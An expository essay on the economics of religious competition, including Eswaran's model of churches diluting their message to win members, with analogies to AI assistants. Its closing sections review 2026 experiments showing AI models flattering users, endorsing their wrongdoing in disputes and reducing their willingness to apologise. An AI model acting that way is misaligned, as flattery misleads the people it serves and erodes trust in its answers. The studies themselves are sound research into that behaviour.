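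Scholars disagree about how far Smith favoured a free market in religion. According to Oslington, in *Adam Smith's Economics of the Church*, the economist Gary Anderson claimed in 1988 that Smith expected free competition to produce the best possible religious institutions. Oslington rejects this reading because Smith wanted the state to keep the sects from persecuting one another and saw benefits in Scotland's established church. He adds that Smith's disagreement with Hume depends on there being very many sects. Ekelund, Hébert and Tollison (2005), in *Adam Smith on Religion and Market Structure*, try to reconcile Smith's passages by arguing that his first choice was open competition and his second was something close to a monopoly that gave people choices within it.

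### Similar churches and painless rules

In the 1960s the sociologist Peter Berger used the market to explain what happens to churches when the state stops enforcing membership. *The Sacred Canopy* (Berger, 1967) argues that churches then have to win voluntary members, who can abandon a religious preference as readily as they adopted it. His next step, as summarised in *From Rationality to Subjectivity* (1997), is that anyone selling to people who are free to refuse has to consider what they want. Berger expected this to make the content of rival churches converge.

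That conclusion holds only if people want much the same thing. When tastes differ, as in the spatial models of strictness, churches that move toward the middle leave room for new churches at the edges. Berger's claim is therefore more plausible for wishes nearly everyone shares, such as the wish for reassurance, than for tastes in worship.

Churches could also become comforting while remaining different from one another. Anderson and Tollison (1992), in *Morality and Monopoly*, argue that people choose churches whose rules forbid what they would have avoided anyway. Competing churches may therefore have long, severe codes of conduct that hardly constrain their members. For example, many medieval heresies glorified poverty, which was easy for followers who were already poor. A monopoly church can impose rules that people would rather not follow, and has a reason to if it collects payments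 from people who break them.

The argument assumes that nobody wants to be constrained. Some people might choose a strict church because it helps them resist temptation, just as others pay for a gym where the staff will keep pressing them to exercise. But the argument still shows why strict-looking rules are poor evidence that a church is willing to displease its members.

### A model of time, money and the message

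*Competition and Performance in the Marketplace for Religion* (Eswaran, 2009; final version 2011) presents a model in which competition between churches can either help or harm. People's tastes are spread evenly around a circle, where each point stands for a style of religious practice, such as Zen meditation or Pentecostal worship. Each church has a fixed position on the circle. The further a church is from a person's taste, the more effort that person needs to get the same benefit from its practices.

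Each person divides her time and income between material goods (x), rest (r) and a spiritual good (s). She tries to maximise

U = α ln x + β ln r + γ ln s,

where α, β and γ are the weights she gives to each. She believes that the amount of the spiritual good she receives is

s = min(k·t, p),

where t is the time she gives to religion, including private prayer and charitable work, and p is the share of her income that she donates. Because only the smaller of k·t and p counts, she wastes nothing by setting p equal to k·t. The church chooses k through its teaching. A higher k means that a given donation needs to go with fewer hours of devotion, so Eswaran calls k the church's laxity.

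In the model, the member is wrong about this, and the church knows it. Only her time makes her more pious, and her money just keeps the church open.

Suppose a member has 100 free hours and $4,000 a month, gives weights of 0.45 to material goods, 0.45 to rest and 0.1 to the spiritual good, and belongs to a church that suits her perfectly. This example ignores the small amount of time that Eswaran assumes people need to enjoy material goods. Solving her problem for three values of k gives the following results.

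| Laxity, k | Hours given | Donation | Spiritual good she believes she receives (k = 1 is 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2 | $263 | 66 |
| 1 | 10.0 | $400 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.6 | $527 | 132 |

When the church raises k from 1 to 2, the member gives a third less time and a third more money. She also feels better off, because she has more free time and thinks she is receiving more of the spiritual good. Eswaran proves that a higher k has these effects whenever material goods take little time to enjoy. A lax message therefore pleases the member and brings the church more money, and she cannot see the harm.

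Eswaran doesn't assume that churches only want money. A church maximises

V = μΠ + (1 − μ)·Q·T·y,

where Q is the number of members, T is the average time they devote to religion, y is their income, and μ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the church puts on profit. Multiplying time by income expresses both parts in money. Profit is

Π = Q(M − c) − F,

where M is the average donation, c is the cost of serving one member and F is the fixed cost of opening. Profit cannot be negative, because the church would have to close. A church that cared only about piety would like to set k at zero, but then it would receive no donations.

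Eswaran spaces n churches evenly around the circle. If one church makes its message laxer than its neighbours', it attracts people near the border between them, and its membership extends to the person who is indifferent between the two churches. Each church chooses the k that maximises V, taking its neighbours' messages as given. In equilibrium all the churches choose the same k, and none would gain by changing it alone. New churches open until one more would make a loss whatever k the churches shared.

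### What competition does in the model

A monopoly church that cares more about profit chooses a laxer message. Competition can make the message even laxer without changing the churches' motives. Suppose two churches have 100 members each, all like the member in the example, and give equal weight to money and piety, counting an hour of devotion as worth $40. At k = 1, each member gives $400 in donations and $400 worth of time. Each counts for half, so the member adds $400 to the church's objective. At k = 2 this falls slightly, to $395, so a church with a guaranteed membership would choose k = 1. But suppose a church with a laxer message than its rival takes five of the rival's members. Ignoring running costs, the totals are as follows.

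| | This church's total | The rival's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both at k = 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| This church at k = 2, rival at k = 1 | $41,500 | $38,000 |
| Both at k = 2 | $39,500 | $39,500 |

Each church does better by choosing the laxer message, whatever the other does. When both choose it, they still have the same 100 members, but the hours given to religion across the two churches fall from 2,000 to about 1,317 a month. Both churches are worse off by their own standards, although their members feel better off. The general reason is that a slight move away from its favourite message hardly changes a church's total hours, while each new member adds substantially to them.

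New churches also bring variety, which has the opposite effect. People can find a church closer to their taste, so they devote more time to religion. If a church suits a member so poorly that an hour's worth of practice takes her 1.25 hours of effort, then at k = 1 she completes only 8.9 hours' worth and gives $355. To separate variety from rivalry, Eswaran ran a simulation that fixed each church's share of the population at 1/n, so that no church could gain members from another. As the number of churches rose to three, their messages became stricter. From the fourth church onward, each had so few members that it had to ask for more money to stay open, and the messages became laxer again.

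When the simulated churches competed for members, their messages became laxer with each new arrival. At first each church's profit even rose, because laxer messages brought in more donations. Total piety, the time that people gave to religion, still increased until there were eight churches, because the benefit of variety outweighed the dilution. Free entry led to nine churches, one more than the number that maximized total piety, but total piety stayed around 0.5 on Eswaran's scale for anything from seven to ten churches. The turning point also depends on the assumed costs and tastes, so we can't use the simulation to determine how many real churches are too many.

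Eswaran suggests that this rise and fall may explain why studies of religious variety and participation disagree. A 2006 study of 30 European countries found less belief and practice where there was more variety, while supporters of competition have stressed the vitality of American religion. This is possible, but a curve that rises and then falls can fit a result in either direction unless someone also measures where it turns.

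In Eswaran's model, a subsidy to a monopoly church either improves its message or leaves it unchanged. If the church is making a profit and already has the message it prefers, extra money gives it no reason to change. If it is struggling to stay open, the subsidy lets it ask for less money and more devotion. This result supports Hume's policy of paying the clergy salaries, though he would have disliked the reason. He wanted salaries to make the clergy idle and religion quieter, whereas in the model the subsidy leads people to spend more time on religion.

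The form of the subsidy would matter more if churches were competing. A payment per member makes every defector from a rival more valuable, so, by Eswaran's formula, churches that already cover their costs would have a stronger reason to dilute their messages. A fixed grant, such as Hume's fixed salary, wouldn't have this effect because it doesn't change what a church gains from one more member.

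The best arrangement in the simulation is a single church with several religious orders. The Catholic Church, for instance, has Carmelites for contemplative people and Jesuits for those drawn to education. The orders provide variety, while the central authority sets one value of k for all of them and stops them from recruiting one another's members. The simulated church chooses eight orders, and people give more time to religion than they do with nine competing churches.

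But this works only if the centre wants piety and can control what the orders preach. In Hume's story about indulgences, the church had two orders that could do a profitable job, and the one that got it exaggerated its message. The pope needed the money, so he had little reason to stop it. Smith compared the begging friars, who lived entirely on offerings, to soldiers who get no pay unless they plunder. Eswaran also admits that nothing counters a monopoly's particular reading of scripture when it has no challengers, a problem the model leaves out.

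### What the model counts as dilution

The result depends heavily on how Eswaran measures a good message. By that measure, an hour of charitable work makes a member more pious, but a donation that pays someone else to do the same work does not. Churches that encourage giving therefore score badly partly by definition.

The measure also doesn't depend on whether a church's teachings are true. A church that taught its members something false and persuaded them to pray about it for twice as long would score better. Nor does it measure comfort directly, since a church could stop preaching about hell and promise everyone salvation without changing k. Doctrine could matter only through a church's position on the circle, which is fixed once the church opens. Eswaran's churches can drift toward an easier standard of devotion, but they can't do what Hume feared most, which was to adopt new tenets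 to please their audience. The model fits Berger's prediction slightly better, since all the churches end up with the same k despite their different styles.

Hume feared that competition would excite too much devotion, whereas Eswaran's competing churches ask for too little. The difference comes from what attracts members. In Eswaran's model, they always prefer the message that asks for less time, but Smith's austere sects attracted people by asking for more. If heavy demands make a church's promises more credible, as Raynold suggested, a church that lowered its demands could lose people at the border, and the same rivalry would push k down.

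Two further assumptions limit Eswaran's model. Everybody belongs to some church, so nobody gives up religion when the messages become too diluted. Churches also can't vary their effort, so the model leaves out the lazy monopoly that was central to Smith's case. Including laziness would make competition look better.

### When the adviser sets the standard

The part of the argument that might apply to AI is that the supplier also teaches the customer how to judge what it supplies. In the earlier example of the woman who invented a kitchen tool, spending time selling it to strangers improves her decision, much as spending time on devotion makes Eswaran's believers more pious. A strict assistant tells her that she isn't ready to resign until she has sold fifty. A lax one tells her that a polished business plan, which they can write together in an evening, is enough preparation. She feels well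 prepared sooner with the lax assistant, but she hasn't learned whether anyone will buy the tool.

Rivalry would push companies toward the lax assistant only if she got her idea of good preparation largely from the assistant itself and found the lax answer more attractive when choosing between assistants. If she had run a shop before, or had a friend who had, she might see that the plan was no substitute for sales. If she trusted a demanding answer more, competition could favour the strict assistant.

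The company would also need to gain from her choice. Eswaran's churches gain from laxity because each member gives more and new members arrive. A company that charges a flat subscription gains only from new users, so its incentive depends on how many users are close to switching. A company that earns more when she talks longer, for example through advertising, may gain from the lax answer even without rivals. Companies with high fixed costs and few users would be under extra pressure, like the small churches that had to raise k to stay open.

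Finally, a church in the model has to preach the same message to everyone. When it softens the message to attract people at the border, its most committed members also give less time. A church that cares about piety counts this as a loss, which keeps k from rising further. An assistant can adjust its answers to each user, so a company can win over someone who is about to leave without lowering the standard for its committed users. Users who want candour might then still get it, but the company would have less reason to limit how much it softens answers for everyone else.

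## What the evidence shows about churches following their members

The models of strictness and laxity show what churches would do if they had certain aims, but not how far real churches adjust their teaching to keep members. Corbi and Sanches (2022), in *What Drives Religiosity in America?*, tried to measure this for the United States. They place churches on a scale from liberal to conservative, instead of from lax to strict, and compare their actual positions with the ones they would take if they wanted as many members as possible. They adapted the method from research on newspapers, which follow their readers more closely than churches follow their members.

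### Inferring a church's position

Corbi and Sanches infer how liberal or conservative each American church was from who joined it, because no archive records this for every year since the 1970s. They use General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2018, with about 2,000 Americans interviewed in each wave, to compare five groups: evangelical Protestants, mainline Protestants (older and mostly more liberal denominations, such as the Episcopalians), Black Protestants, Catholics and Jews. They also use the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey with more than 450,000 respondents between 2006 and 2018, which is large enough to compare 14 groups, with evangelical Lutherans separate from mainline ones.

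Let v be a person's own position, from 0 for extremely liberal to 1 for extremely conservative, and let c be the position of a church. Joining that church is worth

u = −g(c − v)² + q + e

to her. The number g measures how much a mismatch in views puts people off. Everything else that makes the church attractive in a given year, such as its clergy, its buildings or its television channels, goes into q, and e is her private taste. She can also join no church, an option that has its own value but no position on the line.

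Expanding the square produces the term 2gcv, which makes it possible to find c. The more conservative a person is, the more a church with a high c gains relative to one with a low c, and the size of that gain shows how far apart the two churches are.

The estimates confirm that people prefer churches close to their own views. In the election survey, g is about 2.17. Suppose a woman at 0.2 is choosing between a church at 0.2 and an otherwise equally attractive church at 0.8. The mismatch lowers the second church's appeal to her by 2.17 × 0.6² = 0.78, so she is 46 percent as likely to choose it as the first. With the General Social Survey's estimate of 3.47, the figure is 29 percent.

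As a check, Corbi and Sanches compared the positions they inferred for 17 denominations with a 2001 survey in which about 9,000 clergy described their own politics. The correlation was 0.9, and most denominations lay close to the line of exact agreement, so the method seems to place denominations well at one point in time. The check doesn't show that the method can detect a church changing its position, because it uses a single year from each survey.

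The method also assumes that people bring their views to church rather than learn them there. In support, Corbi and Sanches cite Margolis, who argues that Americans form party loyalties in adolescence and early adulthood, before they settle into a religion as parents. The estimates also hardly change when the model includes income, education and age. Corbi and Sanches count the match with the clergy survey as further support, but that argument is weak, because clergy and members would also match if the clergy had persuaded the members.

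### Further from the middle than demand would put them

In the model, each church chooses c to maximise

θSN − ψ(c − μ)²,

where S is the share of the population that joins, N is the population, θ is what each member is worth to the church, and μ is the position its clergy believe in. The number ψ measures how much the clergy dislike departing from that position. The best choice is

c = μ + (θ/2ψ) · N · ∂S/∂c,

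where ∂S/∂c is the change in the church's share when it moves slightly to the right. Clergy with a low ψ go where the members are, and clergy with a high ψ stay near μ.

Corbi and Sanches had too little data to estimate θ/2ψ for every church. Instead, they calculated where the churches would stand if they all cared only about membership, and compared those positions with the ones they had inferred. The lines they fitted to the results imply the following:

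| Church's inferred position | Membership-maximizing position, General Social Survey | Membership-maximizing position, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

A church that cared only about gaining members would stand fairly near the middle, whatever its tradition. Berger expected competition to make churches more alike, and on these estimates they do have an incentive to converge, but they have not followed it. The gap between that position and where churches actually stand is widest for the groups at either end. Part of the gap could come from the method, which rescales the inferred positions to fill the range from 0 to 1, but Corbi and Sanches find much the same gap when they use the clergy's own descriptions of their politics.

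They attribute the gap to the clergy's convictions, and clergy views do differ widely between denominations. In a 2024 Lifeway Research survey of Protestant pastors, reported by Christianity Today, 53 percent of Methodists supported same-sex marriage, compared with 4 percent of Baptists and 1 percent of Pentecostals. Lifeway's McConnell did not expect pastors' positions to change much, because moral and doctrinal beliefs seldom do. But 27 percent of pastors under 45 saw nothing wrong with same-sex marriage, compared with 15 percent of those aged 65 and over, so a denomination could shift as its older clergy retire, even if no pastor changed their mind.

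Financial interest, rather than conviction, could also explain this result. The model treats a church's income as proportional to its number of members, although members of strict churches tend to give more. A church that did better financially with a small, generous membership than with a large, casual one would appear in these estimates to be giving up members for its principles.

The size of the groups also matters, because "evangelical" covers thousands of separate congregations and nobody chooses a position for all of them. A Baptist pastor may already hold the position that brings the most people to his own church, given competition from the other Baptist church down the road, even if evangelicals as a whole would attract more people by moving toward the middle.

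### Members who left and churches that stayed put

The share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose from 6.8 percent in 1974 to 23 percent in 2018. Over the same period, how liberal or conservative Americans called themselves hardly changed. But from the 1990s on, far fewer of them thought homosexual relations were always wrong, and somewhat fewer thought the same of sex before marriage. The "shift to the left" that Corbi and Sanches study is therefore mostly a change in views on sexual morality.

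They combined the three answers into one measure and calculated what would have happened if the population had kept its 1974 views. The unaffiliated share in 2018 would have been about 10 percentage points lower, so the change in views accounts for roughly half of the growth, or slightly more. They also calculated what would have happened if people's views had changed as they did, but every church had moved to the position that would maximize its membership. The unaffiliated share would have been lower in every year and would have grown much more slowly.

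At face value, this means that churches lost many people they could have kept. In *The Decline of Religiosity in America*, a 2024 revision of the same working paper, Corbi and Sanches still find that churches do not adjust when society's moral values change, but they now conclude that more liberal teaching could only partly offset the growth of the unaffiliated.

The calculation calls for caution because it assumes that a church could change its teaching and keep everything else that attracted people to it, which the model represents as q. If people value a church partly because it doesn't change its teaching to suit them, moving toward their views would also lower q.

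Holding moderate positions did not keep mainline Protestant churches from losing members. Protestants fell from 64 to 46 percent of the population between 1974 and 2018, and the mainline denominations account for almost all of that decline. Changes in people's views explain little of it. Corbi and Sanches find that mainline churches became less attractive to people of every outlook, for reasons their model can't identify. Evangelical churches lost members because of the change in views, but they became more attractive in other ways, and evangelicals made up 22 percent of the population in both 1974 and 2018.

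The data stop in 2018. More recent findings from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, suggest that the long decline of American Christianity may be levelling off, as discussed in Religion News Service's *America isn’t becoming less spiritual. It’s becoming differently spiritual* (2025). If so, an explanation based on changing values would need to account for the slowdown.

On this evidence, American churches have drifted toward their audience less than the spatial models predict. But what people hear can change even if no church changes, because people who dislike a message can leave for another church or for none. In the same way, if users moved to whichever AI assistant flattered them most, the average answer they received would become more flattering even if no company retrained its model. A company would hold its position, as many churches have, only if its leaders had a firm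 view of how the assistant should answer and were willing to lose users over it.

### What neighbouring churches preach

A political scale leaves out most of what preachers talk about. *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons* covers much more, measuring the themes, moral language, personal values and emotional tone in sermon transcripts from 4,925 Christian churches in six denominations and 1,358 counties. The researchers then worked out how much of the variation lay between counties, between denominations and between individual churches.

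Most of the variation in sermons was between individual churches, with less between denominations and hardly any between counties. Churches differed, for example, in how much excited, positive emotion their sermons expressed and how much they endorsed traditional moral values. Denominations differed in how liberal or conservative their values were and in how much they said about ritual.

This is what one would expect if churches served niches. Neighbouring churches might give very different sermons, one exuberant and another sombre, while the overall mix would be similar from county to county. The result doesn't fit the idea that each church reflects the population around it. But a county contains many kinds of people, so a church could follow its own members closely without resembling the county as a whole.

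The pattern also doesn't explain why the churches differ. Sermons would also vary if pastors preached as they pleased, and people could then choose the churches they preferred. There were only about five sermons per church, so some of the variation may reflect whatever series a pastor happened to be preaching. Most importantly, a comparison between churches can't measure drift, which would require sermons from the same churches over many years and records of who joined and left.

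Location matters more when pastors talk about elections. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, describes a study led by the political scientist Marc Jacob of more than 88,000 sermons, mostly from evangelical churches. In the three months surrounding the 2024 presidential election, nearly 15 percent of the churches engaged in direct political advocacy. Rates of advocacy closely matched the partisan makeup of the local county, and churches outside swing states took part too. Many evangelical pastors answer to no central authority, so they are free to say what their listeners want to hear or what they themselves think, and a pastor in a heavily Republican county may well agree with his neighbours.

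### Whether competition removed hell from the pulpit

According to a popular account, churches that had to compete for members stopped preaching about hell because it frightened people away. For this to be true, preaching about hell must have declined, and competition must have caused the decline.

The motive is plausible. In *The Emotional Toll of Hell*, Azim Shariff and Lara Aknin (2014) found that belief in heaven went with greater happiness and life satisfaction, and belief in hell with less, across countries and across individuals. In an experiment, people prompted to think about hell felt worse afterwards. Still, the threat of hell can make a church more valuable if the church also offers a way to escape it, and a believer who is sure of her own salvation may not find the doctrine uncomfortable.

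More Americans believe in heaven than in hell. In Pew's 2014 survey, 72 percent believed in heaven and 58 percent in hell, and in 2021 the figures were 73 and 62 percent. Pew switched from telephone interviews to an online panel between the two surveys, so the increase for hell may not be real, but there is no sign that belief in hell has collapsed.

A study summarised in a Lumen Learning course reader found that Americans had become slightly more likely to believe in an afterlife, even as fewer of them prayed, attended services or believed in God. People seem to have kept a comforting part of religion while dropping its duties. But many of them had stopped going to church, so the study is poor evidence about what churches were teaching.

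Pew Research Center's *The Digital Pulpit* (2019) covers 49,719 sermons that 6,431 churches shared online between 7 April and 1 June 2019. The phrase that most distinguished evangelical sermons from those of other traditions was "eternal hell", including variants such as "eternity in hell". Yet only one in ten evangelical churches posted a sermon that used it during those eight weeks. In Pew's 2014 survey, about four in five evangelicals believed in hell, so preachers may say much less about hell than their listeners' beliefs would allow.

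The count covers that phrase and its variants but not the word "hell" by itself, so it may understate how often preachers raised the subject. The period also included Easter, when sermons may be unusual, and the churches in the sample were larger and more urban than average.

A single season of sermons also can't show a decline, which would require comparable sermons from several decades. To attribute a decline to competition, researchers would have to show that mentions of hell fell earlier or further where people had more churches to choose from. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as changes in what seminaries teach or in how people think about punishment, because preachers might stop mentioning hell when they no longer believe in it, even if they aren't afraid of losing members.

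### Strict denominations abroad

Many denominations that teach eternal punishment have done well in open competition. Hanson and Xiang (2013), in *Exporting Christianity*, studied 130 US-based Protestant denominations with followers abroad. The study's measure of strict doctrine includes beliefs that the Bible is infallible, that Christ will soon return and that non-believers will suffer eternally, as well as rules about dress, alcohol and sex. Between 1970 and 2005, Pentecostal and similar groups increased their share of these denominations' foreign followers from 22 to 37 percent, while the mainline share fell from 23 to 12 percent.

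Strict denominations had a particular advantage in countries with more natural disasters and disease outbreaks, and in countries with weaker government health services. Hanson and Xiang explain this with the club-good theory, arguing that mutual help among members is worth more where other help is scarce or expensive. In Haiti, for instance, strict American denominations were the most active Protestant groups even before the 2010 earthquake, and their activity rose sharply after it.

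The comparison accounts for some denominations being popular everywhere and some countries being more religious than others. Hanson and Xiang also tested how often a church holds communion, a feature of doctrine that should make no difference, and found no similar pattern.

These results don't isolate the effect of teaching about hell, because the measure combines it with several other beliefs and rules. Someone may join for the practical help and put up with the doctrine. But the results are evidence against the idea that competition must drive out frightening teachings. The denominations also didn't need to adapt their message to grow. Most settled their doctrine early and have changed it only slowly since, so the market changed mainly because people chose among existing messages.

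Churches' costs can also shift a religious market. The American Economic Association's *Tax breaks and the composition of religious markets* (2025) describes a later paper in which Corbi and Sanches found that Brazil's tax exemptions for churches sped up the decline of Catholic dominance and helped evangelical denominations grow. The exemptions are another possible cause of the Pentecostal growth that the spatial model explains by Catholic moderation.

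### Why counting denominations misled researchers

In the 1990s, many sociologists and economists argued that competition strengthens religion, and they expected more people to take part where they had more churches to choose from. Researchers usually measured choice with a pluralism index,

P = 1 − Σ sⱼ²,

where sⱼ is denomination j's share of all the church members in a town or county. P is 0 if they all belong to one denomination, and it approaches 1 if they are spread over many small ones. Researchers then looked at whether places with a higher P also had higher participation, meaning the proportion of residents who belonged to any church.

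In *Religious Pluralism and Participation* (2002), David Voas, Daniel Olson and Alasdair Crockett found a basic flaw in this method. The same membership figures go into both measures, so the two can rise and fall together for purely arithmetical reasons. The invented towns below have one large denomination and one small one.

| Town | Large denomination, share of residents | Small denomination, share of residents | Participation | Pluralism, P |
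|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.44 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 40% | 0.38 |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.32 |
| D | 30% | 5% | 35% | 0.24 |
| E | 30% | 10% | 40% | 0.38 |
| F | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.48 |

More pluralism goes with lower participation in towns A to C, where only the large denomination varies in size, and with higher participation in towns D to F, where only the small one varies. Both patterns can arise without competition affecting anyone, because the sign of the correlation depends on whether large or small denominations vary more from place to place. The older studies could therefore find an effect in either direction where none existed. A 2001 review by Chaves and Gorski, which Eswaran cites, had already concluded that there was little support for a positive link between pluralism and participation.

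Montgomery proposed a test that doesn't use the index in *A Formalization and Test of the Religious Economies Model* (2003). He counts one place as more competitive than another only if it has every denomination the other has and at least one more. A county with Baptists, Methodists and Catholics is more competitive than one with only Baptists and Methodists, but his test can't rank it against a county with Baptists and Lutherans. The ranking doesn't depend on the sizes of the denominations, so it avoids the arithmetical problem.

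Montgomery's model predicted higher participation in more competitive places. He tested it on New York towns in 1865 and American counties in 1990, and found that the more competitive counties tended to have lower participation. This does not prove that competition drives people away, because denominations decide where to open churches, and one that is looking for people without a church may go where participation is already low. The theory is also less clear than it seems, because when one church works harder to attract people, its rivals may do the same or may give up on the people it is likely to win.

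Sociologists have since moved away from the question. According to *Religion Unbundled* (2026), much recent work on American religion falls outside the "religious economy" approach. Even a reliable answer about participation would be weak evidence about drift, because devotion and dilution at first rose together in Eswaran's simulation.

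## Whether users want assistants that flatter them

Most of the American churches described above kept their positions and lost members. A company that mainly wants users would be quicker to give them what they like, so the pressure on AI assistants to flatter depends on how much flattery people want. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, people gave higher ratings to an assistant that took their side and were more willing to use it again. In the other, people slightly preferred an ordinary assistant to a more supportive one.

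### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and seven models that anyone can download. Some prompts were general requests for advice. Others came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The table gives the share of answers that endorsed the user's action, among those that took a clear position on it.

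| Prompts | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 disputes in which the forum blamed the author | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 harmful or dishonest acts | no comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Stanford University's account of the research (2026) applies the figure to the first two sets of prompts combined. It seems to be a difference in percentage points, since nothing can be 49 percent more frequent than zero. On general advice, then, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did, rather than about one and a half times as often.

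Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a flattering or a critical assistant. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how the flattering version changed the average ratings, compared with the critical one.

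| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After critical advice, 75 percent of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after flattering advice. Yet participants preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 percent more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13 percent higher.

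A friendly tone made no difference to how right people thought they were, so warmth doesn't explain the effect on their judgement. People trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering models as fair or honest.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers instructed the comparison model to be critical of the user but polite. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, which is a fair reason for leaving them out. But without them, the experiments show only that people prefer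 approval to disapproval. They can't show whether people would like more approval than assistants already give, because the flattering model in the live chats endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

### Advice on economic choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included both of the missing comparisons. They recruited about 1,500 Americans. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to work for a given wage and how to forecast a company's earnings.

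In one task, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. There was a 10 percent chance that the money would be lost; otherwise, the stranger would receive double the amount. She first said whether she was leaning toward sending a substantial amount or little or nothing. Then she either decided alone or spent up to four minutes discussing the choice with an assistant, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help her feel confident about her leaning. Every participant made some decisions under each condition, without knowing how the assistants differed.

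The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. About 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the rest opposed it. If this had pushed people further in the direction they were leaning, those who leaned opposite ways would have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between the average decisions of participants who leaned up, meaning toward the larger number (such as sending more money), and those who leaned down. They expressed the gap in standard deviations to make the 30 tasks comparable.

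| Condition | Change among people leaning up | Change among people leaning down | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic assistant | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant brought the groups 0.22 standard deviations closer, closing about a fifth of the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann found at least weak statistical evidence of convergence in ten individual tasks and of divergence in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. The more sycophantic assistant, 77 percent of whose arguments supported the participant, cancelled this convergence but did not drive people apart, leaving the gap about as wide as it was without any AI.

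Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic assistant would increase the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann had just asked these experts how sycophantic the assistant would be, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

The most likely explanation is that the assistant gave people useful information along with the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence was greater when it stated more objective facts, but not when the conversation lasted longer, so extra time to think doesn't seem to be the reason.

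Conlon and Schwardmann add that people may correct for an assistant's tendency to agree with them. Suppose the evidence gives a business a 30 percent chance of success, and an assistant usually shifts its estimate by 20 points toward the user's view. It tells an enthusiast 50 percent and a sceptic 10 percent. If both know the size of the usual shift, they correct for it and arrive at 30 percent. If a new version shifts its estimate by 30 points and they still correct for only 20, the enthusiast hears 60 percent and concludes 40, while the sceptic hears zero and concludes 20. In this model, flattery does harm only when there is more of it than people expect. That would fit the finding that the ordinary assistant produced less convergence among people who seldom used AI.

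The explanation is plausible for a forecast or a tax calculation, but people can't correct for a slant they don't notice, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often called flattering models objective. Convergence is also not always an improvement. When a task has no correct answer, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, two people may converge because the assistant has nudged both toward its own answer.

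### Why the studies disagree

The difference in comparison groups could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a critical assistant persuades a woman that she owes her sister an apology, while an ordinary one leaves her view unchanged. The ordinary assistant would seem to have made her less willing to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' design, but to have had no effect in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

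Research on political attitudes supports this explanation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with one that questioned their views, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The validating version made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning version had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the research, standard models had no effect on attitudes.

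In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues provide another check by comparing flattering and neutral advice about conflicts in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who received flattering advice did not blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less than those who received neutral advice. These outcomes differ slightly from the ones Cheng and colleagues measured, but the results suggest that some of the difference in the earlier experiments came from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

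The subject of the advice probably matters too. Someone who asks about a quarrel has her self-image at stake and may never learn whether she was in the wrong. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, could earn a bonus for a correct answer, which gave them a reason to prefer information to comfort. The convergence was about as strong in moral tasks as in others, but the moral tasks involved small sums and strangers, so they were very different from a quarrel with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved.

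The two studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly recorded decisions, many of them with real money, whereas Cheng and colleagues mostly recorded opinions and intentions. A person loses nothing by saying they were in the right, and may still apologise the next day to keep the peace.

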